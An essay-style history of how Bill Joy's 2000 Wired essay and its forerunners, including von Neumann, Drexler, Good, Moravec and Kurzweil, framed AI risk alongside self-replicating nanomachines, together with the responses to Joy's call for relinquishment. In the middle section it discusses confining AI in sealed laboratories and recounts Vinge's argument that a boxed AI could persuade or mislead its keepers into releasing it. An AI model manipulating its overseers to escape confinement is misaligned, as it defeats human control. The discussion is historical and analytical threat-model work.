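# How the grouping of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics shaped early thinking about AI risk

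## Self-replicating machines and AI before 2000

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*, the American computer scientist Bill Joy treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) as a single danger. He included intelligent machines under robotics. He grouped the three technologies because their products could all self-replicate, meaning they could make working copies of themselves, which could then make further copies. For several years afterwards, most discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treated it as part of this group, alongside engineered plagues and runaway molecular machines.

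Joy assembled the group from older ideas. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine in the 1940s. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler applied that logic at the molecular scale and discussed AI alongside it. Another argument, in print since 1965, concerned machines that design better machines and did not depend on self-replication. By the late 1990s a fairly small number of people were discussing all these ideas together.

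### Von Neumann's automaton

If a self-replicating machine contains a complete plan of itself, that plan has to include a plan of the plan, which has to include another, without end. In 1948, John von Neumann presented a solution in which the machine follows a single description as instructions to build a new machine, then copies the description into the new machine without interpreting it.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) uses letters to set out the scheme. A is a constructor that can build any machine from the parts around it, given a description of that machine. B is a copier that duplicates a description without interpreting it. C is a controller that switches A and B on in the right order. The description of a machine X is written f(X). To replicate, the apparatus uses its own description, f(A + B + C). C first has B copy the description, then has A read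 it and build a second A + B + C, and finally attaches the copy to the new machine. There are now two of (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C) instead of one. This avoids an infinite regress because f(A + B + C) describes only the apparatus and doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which the new machine gets from the copier.

If the machine also includes some further device D and its description, it builds a D each time it reproduces. If the copier makes an error in the part of the description that covers D, the offspring has an altered D and passes the alteration on. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of mid-century work on self-reproducing machines, von Neumann excluded crystals, which also "reproduce", because he required inheritable mutations of this kind. He wanted machines whose descendants could take on harder problems than their ancestors had managed, and danger was not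 part of his reasoning.

Cells turned out to work similarly. Enzymes copy DNA without interpreting it, and other machinery follows its instructions to build proteins. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* opens with a passage in which the biologist Sydney Brenner credits von Neumann with separating the description from the constructor. Brenner contrasts him with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who in 1944 had thought that chromosomes were both the plan and the builder.

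Still, von Neumann's proof was about logic, and it assumed a good deal. He imagined the physical machine in what Freitas and Merkle describe as a "sea" or stockroom of spare parts. He said nothing about fuel, and the machine had no means of repairing itself. The only version he designed in detail existed on a grid of squares. The machine and its description needed about 200,000 squares, so many that nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. He had removed the logical objection to self-replicating machines, but the later fears depend on whether anyone could build one that supplied itself from raw matter, which is a separate engineering question.

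Software mostly avoids the stockroom problem, since a copy needs only memory and running time. *From Idea to Reality* separates logical self-reproduction from physical self-reproduction. The first experimenter it describes in the logical category is Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 began running self-copying numbers on the computer that von Neumann's group had built at Princeton. Each number occupied a square in a strip of memory and copied itself to other squares under fixed rules. When Barricelli changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with help from another, cooperating clusters formed, and so did parasites. In 1960 he had clusters compete for space by playing a simple game. Some lineages got better at the game, though in at least one run a parasite stopped its host from improving.

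The physicist Freeman Dyson warned about physical replicators in 1972, and Freitas and Merkle count him among the earliest to do so. He imagined an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. He said that, used unwisely, it offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster", but he assumed that its programs would always stay under human control. Novelists had been less optimistic for decades. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories go on stripping the planet of minerals after the war they served has ended.

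### Drexler's assembler and grey goo

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects by placing molecules precisely. It centered on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build many kinds of structure, including another assembler. Drexler cited the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by following instructions, as evidence that something like this was possible. An assembler would work in a similar way but with a wider range of materials.

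An assembler combined with a small computer and stored instructions would be a version of von Neumann's automaton the size of a bacterium. Drexler estimated that it would contain about a billion atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator would become 2^36, or more than 68 billion. If the doubling continued, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

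Grey goo is the scenario in which self-replicating machines consume everything alive. In a later chapter, Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, reproduces the passage on its website. The name was partly a joke, since such replicators need not be grey or gooey, but the point was that they could win an evolutionary contest while being less interesting than a species of crabgrass. The replicators in this passage are built to live in the open. In the popular version that followed, an industrial nanomachine gains this ability by accident, which is a much bigger assumption.

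Bacteria prove that replicators of about that size can exist, but not that a machine can be general enough to digest the whole biosphere and still copy itself quickly. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler later conceded that *Engines* (1986) worked to a less conservative standard of proof than his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). He also said that he had never argued that assemblers could be universal in the strong sense.

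Drexler's book discussed AI from the start. He distinguished technical AI, which would design things, from social AI, which would deal with people, and he thought technical AI mattered more and could arrive without social AI. He argued partly from economics that if assemblers make production cheap, design will account for most of a product's remaining cost. The Foresight Institute says it has been interested in AI since its founding for this reason, because machines that could design products thousands of times faster than teams of engineers would be enormously useful even if they lacked the full range of human thought. Assemblers would in turn build faster computers, and AI systems running on those computers would design better assemblers.

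Drexler opened his chapter on dangers by saying that replicators and thinking machines both threatened people and life on Earth. He spent only a couple of paragraphs on grey goo and gave more space to the power these technologies would confer. A state that had assemblers and automated design before its rivals could produce a decisive arsenal very quickly. It would also need its own people less, since machines would do its work and its fighting. Anyone without the two technologies would be at the mercy of those who had them. At least one early reader shared his concern. A piece in the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) mentioned deep, fast "artificial thinking" and invisible machines in the same sentence, and warned that the first replicators "could doom human muscle and mind to irrelevance".

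### Sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler did not think stopping the research would work, because a country that gave it up would leave it to others. He instead proposed two ways to do it safely.

One proposed safeguard was the sealed assembler laboratory, where a researcher could build anything, including dangerous replicators, but take out only information. Breaking the seal would destroy the contents. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains the design by comparing scales. A molecular machine has plenty of room to work in a few cubic microns, and a spark of static electricity is enough to incinerate anything that small. A wall one centimetre thick is ten thousand times the width of a one-micron device, which is like surrounding a person with a wall kilometres thick.

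This deals with accidents, but not with someone who deliberately builds a replicator outside the laboratory. For that, Drexler proposed active shields, defensive systems of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, roughly as white blood cells deal with bacteria. Engineers would develop the shields inside sealed laboratories, with AI systems doing much of the design. A shield would have to be in place before the first replicator it was meant to stop, and it would have to recognise replicators that nobody had seen before. Drexler offered the immune system as a reason to think this possible. The comparison is suggestive but well short of a design, and immune systems sometimes fail.

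Drexler's sealed, thick-walled laboratory suits nanomachines far better than AI, the other danger he described. Nanomachines do physical harm, so researchers can keep them behind a wall and still learn from them. An AI system is useful only for the information it sends out, and a wall that lets information through gives much less protection against a system that could do harm by persuading or misleading the people who read its output. Drexler did also discuss confining AI systems and having them check one another's work.

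### Robots as competitors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that superior robots would displace people in a completely free market, though this prospect did not especially alarm him. In a passage of *Robot* (1999) that Joy later quoted, he compared it to what happened after a land bridge joined the Americas a few million years ago, when placental mammals moved south and displaced nearly all the marsupials there. He argued that robot-run industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up their prices until humans could no longer afford to live.

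The robots in this story multiply because factories build more of them, without attacking anyone or using molecular machines. The argument depends on the phrase "completely free", because Moravec expected people, unlike the marsupials, to restrain their competitors. By taxing and regulating the robot industries, people would keep a comfortable existence for some time. This hopeful half of his forecast is weak because it is unclear how long the arrangement could last once the machines became much more capable than the legislators. Moravec regarded the robots as humanity's "mind children" and was fairly content for them to succeed humans.

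The inventor Ray Kurzweil, then known for a reading machine for the blind, instead expected people to merge with the new machines by taking them into their bodies and minds. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, into a general claim that technology accelerates. From this Kurzweil calculated that a thousand-dollar computer would match the raw processing power of a human brain by about 2019. He also wrote that nanotechnology would need self-replicating machines to be affordable, and that a software fault that failed to stop the copying could be disastrous.

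### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good published a different argument in 1965. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this condition.

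Drexler's grey goo and Good's intelligence explosion are both stories of runaway growth. In grey goo, the number of machines grows until the raw material runs out, while in Good's story ability grows, and a single machine is enough to start the process. The growth is explosive only if each gain in design skill outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement, which Good asserted without showing. If the easy improvements come first and the later ones are much harder, the same loop produces slow progress.

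This line of thought also begins with von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to him, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had about technological change that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the word "singularity" in a 1993 paper and connected it to Good's machine. He wrote that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

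Vinge had read Drexler and disagreed with him about confinement. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do, with only a narrow channel to the outside. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to release. This argument rests on intuition and assumes that the machine would try to get out. But Vinge had found a weakness in Drexler's sealed laboratory, which was not designed to hold something that can talk to its keepers.

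### The lists and the meetings

These writers knew one another's work and often knew one another personally. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, and Moravec's *Book Review* (1986) of it appeared in *Technology Review* that October. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare for the technology the book described. The institute's newsletter *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) had items on nanomachine design, the capacity of human memory, hypertext publishing and the preservation of bodies at low temperature, and a notice that "AI Directions" would appear in the next issue. An internet discussion group on nanotechnology reposted it. The institute held its first conference in 1989. Its members kept discussing how to regulate replicators through the 1990s and began drafting guidelines in 1999.

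The Extropians, a looser and more argumentative group, were a mostly American movement that hoped to use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. They started an email list in 1991, as *The Politics of Transhumanism* records. Subscribers discussed nanotechnology, AI, life extension and the singularity, often in the same thread. Contributors in the late 1990s included Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager from Chicago who wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible.

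The movement's principles included "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", the latter meaning a preference for voluntary, decentralised coordination. People disagreed about how far that committed anyone to libertarian politics, as in an October 1997 exchange under the heading *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*. Whether or not they were libertarians, the movement's members were unlikely to favour government bans on research. They took grey goo and superhuman machines more seriously than almost anyone else did at the time, and on the whole they wanted the technology to come sooner.

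Joy traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar after they had both spoken at a technology conference.

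## Joy's essay of April 2000 and the replies to it

Joy was sitting in that bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when Kurzweil came over to continue an argument he and Searle had begun on a conference panel. Kurzweil said that progress was speeding up and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was offering it as a near-term forecast. Kurzweil gave him part of the forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy was convinced that Kurzweil had understated the dangers.

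Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* about a year and a half later. Most of its ideas came from other people, and readers paid attention largely because of who Joy was. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had been the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Salon (2000) noted that he had last attracted major press attention in 1998, when he was promoting Sun's new networking technology. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) also attributed the attention to Joy's credibility, since the warnings were not entirely new.

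### From dependence on machines to relinquishment

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most assumes machines that do everything better than people can, then follows two branches. In the first, people let machines make more and more of the decisions because those decisions turn out better. Without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it, society eventually becomes too complicated for people to run, and by then switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second branch, people keep control, but only a small elite controls the large systems. The elite no longer needs anyone else's labour, so it might exterminate everyone else, let them dwindle, or keep them contented like domestic animals. Kurzweil's reader learns only on turning the page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured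 a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

Joy started showing Kaczynski's passage to friends and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. He found support for it in Moravec's forecast that robot industries would price humans out of existence. He then flew to Los Angeles to ask for the opinion of the computer designer Danny Hillis, whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This hardly rebuts the passage, because Kaczynski had described a danger that people get used to.

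Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010, and physicists had convinced him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon, if at all. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving for another thirty years. By 2030 they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would make an intelligent robot possible. He also concluded that assemblers were quite likely within twenty years.

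Joy thus used one piece of news about circuits to place both robots and nanomachines in the near future, but neither conclusion followed directly from it. A molecule that works as a switch is far from being a machine that builds things. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* excerpts a reply in which the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that faster chips will not necessarily be smarter, let alone start replicating. Joy partly recognized this, writing that in decades of designing software and processors he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, because the software was so fragile and so plainly unable to think.

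Joy then argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines differed from earlier technologies because they could replicate themselves. A bomb explodes once, while "one bot can become many". In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he gave Walker the example of flu. When someone sneezes, the virus takes over part of the next person's body to copy itself, with nobody directing it. A bomb factory needs workers, and each bomb needs somebody to set it off. The harm from a replicator can go far beyond the original act, and it stops only when the replicator reaches some limit.

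Joy also contrasted genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Governments ran most of this work for military purposes. Joy expected the three newer technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals or small groups with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and each step would look sensible to those taking it. Although the essay dwells on extreme individuals, Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw.

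Joy considered other ways out before proposing his own. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. He also rejected Drexler's active shield, objecting that nothing could prevent it from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere. In a couple of sentences he then dismissed shields against robotics and genetic engineering too, saying that nobody could build them in time and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous as the threat. The autoimmune objection is a serious one against billions of armed nanomachines spread over the planet, but it is much weaker against a vaccine or a network of disease clinics, which are also shields, and Joy had no separate argument about those. His more general reason, which he gave Walker, was that the defender has to stop every virus, including ones nobody has seen, while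 the attacker needs only one to get through.

The remaining option was relinquishment, which for Joy meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. He wrote that the government had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so its own research would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. Countries then agreed to this kind of renunciation in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

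Joy admitted that compliance would be harder to check than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors could distinguish military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well, detect tests and measure radioactivity. Military and commercial work are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wanted inspections like those proposed for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in cyberspace as well as in laboratories, with new protections for intellectual property so that companies would be willing to admit inspectors. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if doing so would seriously harm them personally.

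Joy never specified which lines of research should stop. In a talk at the National Science Foundation that spring, he said "I won't work on nanotechnology" and suggested limiting some research, according to Route Fifty's *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (2000). At Harvard, he stopped short of proposing a body to govern technology, The Harvard Crimson reported. He thus offered a personal refusal and a worldwide inspection regime, but said very little about who would decide what was too dangerous. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark but found the inspection regime impractical.

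### One property, three technologies

In 2000, genetics was the only one of Joy's three technologies that could already produce things that copied themselves. Organisms reproduce naturally, so someone who alters a virus does not have to engineer the copying. Nanotechnology's assembler existed only in designs and simulations. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel, who had written a master's thesis on self-replicating automata, observed that nobody had built a self-replicating machine of ordinary size in the half-century since von Neumann described one. He added that robotics laboratories considered the task very difficult, and that a machine able to "go wild" would be even harder to build.

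Chemists had found a peptide of 32 amino acids that helps to catalyse its own formation, and Joy cited it as evidence that self-replication might be easier than people thought. This is a real case of self-replication outside living cells, but it provides almost no evidence about robots, and The Register made the same complaint.

Joy argued differently for a robot species, writing that once an intelligent robot exists it is "only a small step" to one that makes evolved copies of itself. For a physical robot the step is enormous. Human engineers are intelligent, but none of them can build a computer alone from raw materials, because that takes mines, refineries, chip plants and power stations. A robot clever enough to design its successor would need all of these too. It might get them by taking over an industrial economy or by earning enough to buy from one, but that would be the hard part,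 and Joy did not discuss it. At a robotics conference that September, *Humanoids 2000*, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) cited the poll against Joy. The poll recorded what roboticists expected but not why, so it adds little to the argument about the industry a robot would need to copy itself.

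For software, though, the step really is small, because if the intelligence is in a program, a second copy needs only a second computer. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks and knew that messages passing between machines make runaway copying possible. He set this aside as a "nuisance" that at worst disables a machine or brings down a network, whereas the new technologies could do substantial damage in the physical world. This was a fair account of the viruses and worms of 2000, which did little except spread and break things. But the harm a self-copying program can do depends on what each copy can do. Joy expected machines with human-level computing power by 2030 and knew that software could copy itself, but he never connected the two. Because he treated AI as part of robotics, he looked for self-copying in physical machines, where copying was hardest. He came a little closer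 in his Harvard talk, where he said that when computer code becomes a weapon, the law will have to distinguish it from speech.

Joy's contrast with older weapons is also flawed. He put biological weapons in the older group, yet smallpox copies itself as readily as any engineered virus, so self-replication can't be the difference between the twentieth century's dangers and the twenty-first's. The contrast has to rest on his other claim, that knowledge alone would soon be enough to use the new technologies. The two claims are independent, because replication increases the harm a small act can do, while widely available know-how increases the number of people who can perform it. A nuclear bomb that anyone could build in a shed would be a catastrophe without any replication. In 2000, genetic engineering could plausibly be said to have both properties, while for nanotechnology and robotics both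 were forecasts.

People who accepted the grouping disagreed about which of the three dangers was most urgent. Joy told his Harvard audience that engineered pathogens were the most immediate threat. Kurzweil also put them first, followed by nanomachines, which he thought were at least one decade away and probably more than two, and then dangerous robots. The Extropian philosopher Max More thought genetic engineering was an insignificant danger compared with the other two. Using one word for all three made it easy to miss that they needed attention at different times.

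Joy also conflated three dangers within robotics: competition, dependence and copying. He took competition from Moravec, whose robots displace people through the market without having to copy themselves. He took dependence from Kaczynski. It can arise from a long series of reasonable choices about machines that work well, even if those machines are not hostile and cannot replicate, so a ban on self-replicating devices would not prevent it. Copying, the danger Joy stressed, is the only one of the three that fits the factor he said the three technologies share, and for robots it was the least developed.

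Toth-Fejel challenged the argument about dependence by asking why people would be certain to become dependent when they have a choice. He gave the Amish as an example of people who decline technology. Their example shows that a community can refuse, but not that a whole society will, because a firm or an army that refuses better decisions from machines tends to lose to one that accepts them. The Amish also live in a country that accepts technology and defends them. But Toth-Fejel was right that Kaczynski had partly assumed his conclusion by taking for granted that no one would keep the skills needed to run things without the machines.

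### Society and environment as brakes

John Seely Brown, a researcher associated with Xerox PARC, and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision. They said he had considered where each technology was heading but ignored everything around it, including the people who would object. They opened with the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that a uranium power pack would soon run every household and that cars would have nuclear plants the size of a typewriter. Langer dismissed the remaining obstacles as matters of detail. Brown and Duguid argued that optimists and pessimists make the same mistake when they predict the future from the technology alone.

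Their best evidence was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s but then ran into trouble that nobody could have predicted from the biology. Within a few years European campaigners had put up legal and regulatory obstacles, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis had earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated.

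The case shows that the public can stop a technology when, as with seeds, companies sell it openly and customers can refuse to buy. A secret weapons laboratory has no customers, and a laboratory accident happens too quickly for anyone to organise a boycott. The social checks Brown and Duguid describe work best on slow, visible, commercial technologies. Joy did worry about commercial technologies, so this partly answers him, but it doesn't address his fear of a lone fanatic.

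They pointed out something Joy had missed, that a replicator needs materials, energy and tolerable conditions, and that people can change those conditions. Their example was a tropical seaweed that escaped through aquarium outlet pipes and spread across the sea floor, helped by a suitable habitat and a lack of predators. They argued that artificial replicators would be more delicate, and quoted Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who wanted such machines built, as saying that they work only in carefully controlled environments. Even a natural virus faces limits, because it runs out of hosts if it kills them too efficiently, and people can fight it with quarantine, sanitation and hand washing.

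Brown and Duguid compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, who had warned about a different self-replicator, humanity. Malthus predicted that population would grow geometrically and food production arithmetically, which by 2000 would have meant 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Brown and Duguid argued that people can use an exaggerated threat to justify cruelty, as they used Malthus's reasoning to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and that exaggerating the new threats could lead to a loss of civil liberties.

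These arguments are persuasive about accidents with fragile machines but weaker for pathogens, which evolution has already made robust and whose environment is the human body. An epidemic can kill a great many people before it ends. Their treatment of AI has held up least well. They thought that robots were unable to learn in any significant way and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. Language models have since made conversation with machines routine.

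Brown and Duguid also described Joy's remedy as little more than principled individuals refusing to work, which leaves out the inspections he proposed. The two sides wanted similar things. Brown and Duguid called for radically new institutions, comparable to those the United States invented after 1900 and again after 1945, and Joy told Walker that society lacked the mechanisms it needed and would have to develop them. Brown and Duguid even granted that his alarm was useful, since a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts.

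### Whom a ban would stop

Max More replied within weeks in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He was angry that Joy had ignored years of discussion among Extropians and at the Foresight Institute. He called relinquishment "ethically appalling" and unworkable, arguing that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and weapons. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect.

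More's ethical objection concerned people who were already ill. Joy had acknowledged the promised benefits, but More thought he had given them little weight. Every year of delay in genetics or nanotechnology would mean another year of deaths from diseases that the new tools might cure, and More included ageing among these. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that a person should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and hell is infinitely bad. Such an argument works only if the precaution requires little sacrifice and reduces the danger.

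A ban is worth having if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without a ban, *q* is the chance with one, *L* is the loss if catastrophe comes, and *C* is the benefits people forgo. More said that *C* was far larger than Joy admitted. But if *L* is human extinction, even a small reduction in risk could outweigh a very large *C*, so this objection can't settle the matter on its own. His claim about *q* is a much stronger objection. He thought that a partial ban would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and the power-hungry, so that *q* would be higher than *p*. If so, relinquishment would be a mistake even if *C* were zero. More also said that bare survival was not enough for him and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds, a view few people outside his movement would share.

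More did take runaway superintelligent AI seriously. He said it had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to get further away as researchers made progress. He advised people to integrate the new machines into their bodies and businesses as quickly as possible, so that no separate rival would emerge. More gave no reason to expect that a person with implants would keep pace with a machine that had no biological parts to slow it down, though his advice depends on this.

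Kurzweil, despite his reputation as an optimist, agreed with Joy that the dangers were feasible. He said that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention and that he often ended up defending their feasibility in public debates. He disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up. As Kurzweil read him, Joy would renounce whole fields such as nanotechnology, whereas Kaczynski would renounce all technology. Kurzweil thought that renouncing whole fields was impossible, because nanotechnology was the result of a general trend towards smaller devices that hundreds of unconnected projects were already following. He also thought a ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

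He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular designs but lets the field continue. One example, from the Foresight Institute's draft guidelines, was that nanotechnologists would not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, or in von Neumann's terms, constructors that carry a description of themselves. In what Merkle called a broadcast architecture, each machine has to receive its instructions from a central server, so cutting off the signal stops the copying.

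This rule is a much better proposal than Joy's for nanomachines, since an engineer can tell whether a design breaks it. But it doesn't extend to the other two technologies, even though Joy had found the same property in all three. Kurzweil acknowledged that living things can't use a broadcast architecture, because every cell contains its own DNA. He gave no equivalent for AI, and a program normally contains its complete instructions.

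Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but the damage had stayed well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit of having computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and replied that society would fight lethal replicators far harder. It probably would, but average damage is the wrong measure. Antivirus companies can fail often because they can repair the harm afterwards, but a single failure to stop a plague or a replicator loose in the biosphere could be irreparable. This is why Joy thought the defence would have to be perfect.

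Freitas and Merkle made a tighter version of the complaint about bans in 2004. They argued that attempts to block research on molecular nanotechnology will fail, and that they will mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences. The second premise matters more, because a ban that failed equally everywhere would merely be useless, while one that only law-abiding laboratories obey makes an attack more likely to succeed. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds on a British act of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. According to Reynolds, the result was that German missiles fell on London and British ones didn't fall on Germany. The example is poor evidence, because nearly seventy years separate the act from the missiles, and a ban on private experiments in one country is quite unlike an inspected treaty.

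Their own proposal was to ban only the most dangerous designs. Societies already treat road flares, fireworks, plastic explosives and nuclear warheads differently, although all burn or explode, and nanomachines could be sorted the same way. In 2000, Robert Freitas had suggested, as a first step, an immediate international moratorium on self-sufficient foraging replicators built as non-biological hardware. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential for preparing a defence. Like Joy, he saw no great danger in things that replicated only inside a computer.

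Joy replied to Freitas in late 2000 that any nanomachine shield against runaway replicators looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. His emphasis had changed by the time of Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), where he said that the technologies wouldn't stop themselves and that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle quoted this as an admission that he had finally changed his mind. His new position is certainly closer to differential technological development, Bostrom's name for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, than to everyone stopping together. In the same interview, Joy said he had written two book manuscripts and published neither. The first was a warning that the attacks of September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second was meant to say what to do, but he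 was not satisfied with his prescriptions.

### Treaties, inspectors and AI

The sociologist James Hughes accepted that Joy's dangers were real, including plagues, nanomachines and machines with wills of their own, and still thought relinquishment hopeless. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, tested it against the history of arms control, which included both nuclear agreements and the treaty that Joy had held up as a model. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of investigation or enforcement. After signing it, the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their weapons programmes. Negotiators spent the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections, and in 2001 the United States rejected it, citing commercial secrets and the confidentiality of its own biodefence research. (Hughes wrote that it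 withdrew from the convention itself, which is a mistake.)

This considerably weakens Joy's example. The American renunciation showed that a country can decide it is safer without a weapon, whatever its rivals do, but not that anyone could verify the same decision elsewhere. The protocol failed because of the conflict between inspection and proprietary information that Joy had predicted. The convention is also narrower than his proposal. It prohibits weapons but leaves biologists free to study disease, whereas Joy wanted to limit knowledge. Hughes thought a ban on knowledge would itself be harmful, because researchers need to work with smallpox and anthrax to make vaccines against them, and because epidemics also occur naturally.

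Hughes wanted international agencies that could carry out inspections, backed by sanctions and ultimately by military force, instead of bans. Satellites would scan for heat from nanomachines replicating in the wild. Manufacturers would program DNA synthesisers to refuse dangerous sequences and would sell them only to approved laboratories, as the biologist George Church had suggested. Governments would pay for defences that no market would fund, partly by taxing the companies that profited from the risky technologies. Hughes acknowledged that AI fitted this scheme badly, because inspectors can visit a reactor or a germ laboratory but he thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research. He proposed instead that the groups that fight computer viruses watch the world's networks for signs of machines acting on their own.

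Hughes's objection to Joy's proposal partly applies to his own. He dismissed relinquishment because governments would never agree to it, but after describing how the United Nations had failed to compel Iran, North Korea or Sudan, he proposed a stronger United Nations. He conceded that this might sound as quixotic as a ban. Countries would give up less under his plan than under Joy's, because a country that accepts inspectors keeps the medicine and industry it would lose by relinquishing a field.

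In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil, the two original opponents, wrote together in the *New York Times* to condemn the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as a recipe for a weapon. They asked for international agreements to limit such publications. This fit Joy's case for relinquishing some knowledge, and it was fine-grained enough for Kurzweil to accept. It also concerned biology, the only one of the three fields whose products already replicated. Interviewed the following year by Huang (2006) in *How much do we need to know?*, Joy argued for limiting access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power.

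In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) answered Joy about AI alone, arguing that nobody could verify a ban on it. A nuclear bomb takes a few known technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, but strong AI, meaning a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought, might be reached by many routes, and McGinnis wrote that the research "can be done in a garage". He also argued that countries that gave it up would hand a military advantage to those that didn't. His description of AI research was reasonable at the time, but the largest AI systems now depend on huge data centres, which makes them more like nuclear plants, and easier to find, than he expected.

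He also took Joy's oath seriously and listed four problems with it. Many scientists would refuse to swear it because they didn't share Joy's forecast. Governments would not let their scientists keep it, since computing mattered too much to defence. Private industry would pay scientists well to break it. And scientists who sincerely wanted to keep it would often be unable to, because no one can predict which discoveries will advance AI. This last problem is the most serious, since better incentives would not remove it. Dertouzos had made a similar point about technology in general in 2000, when he asked how anyone could judge inventions beforehand if people still couldn't agree on whether cars had been a good thing.

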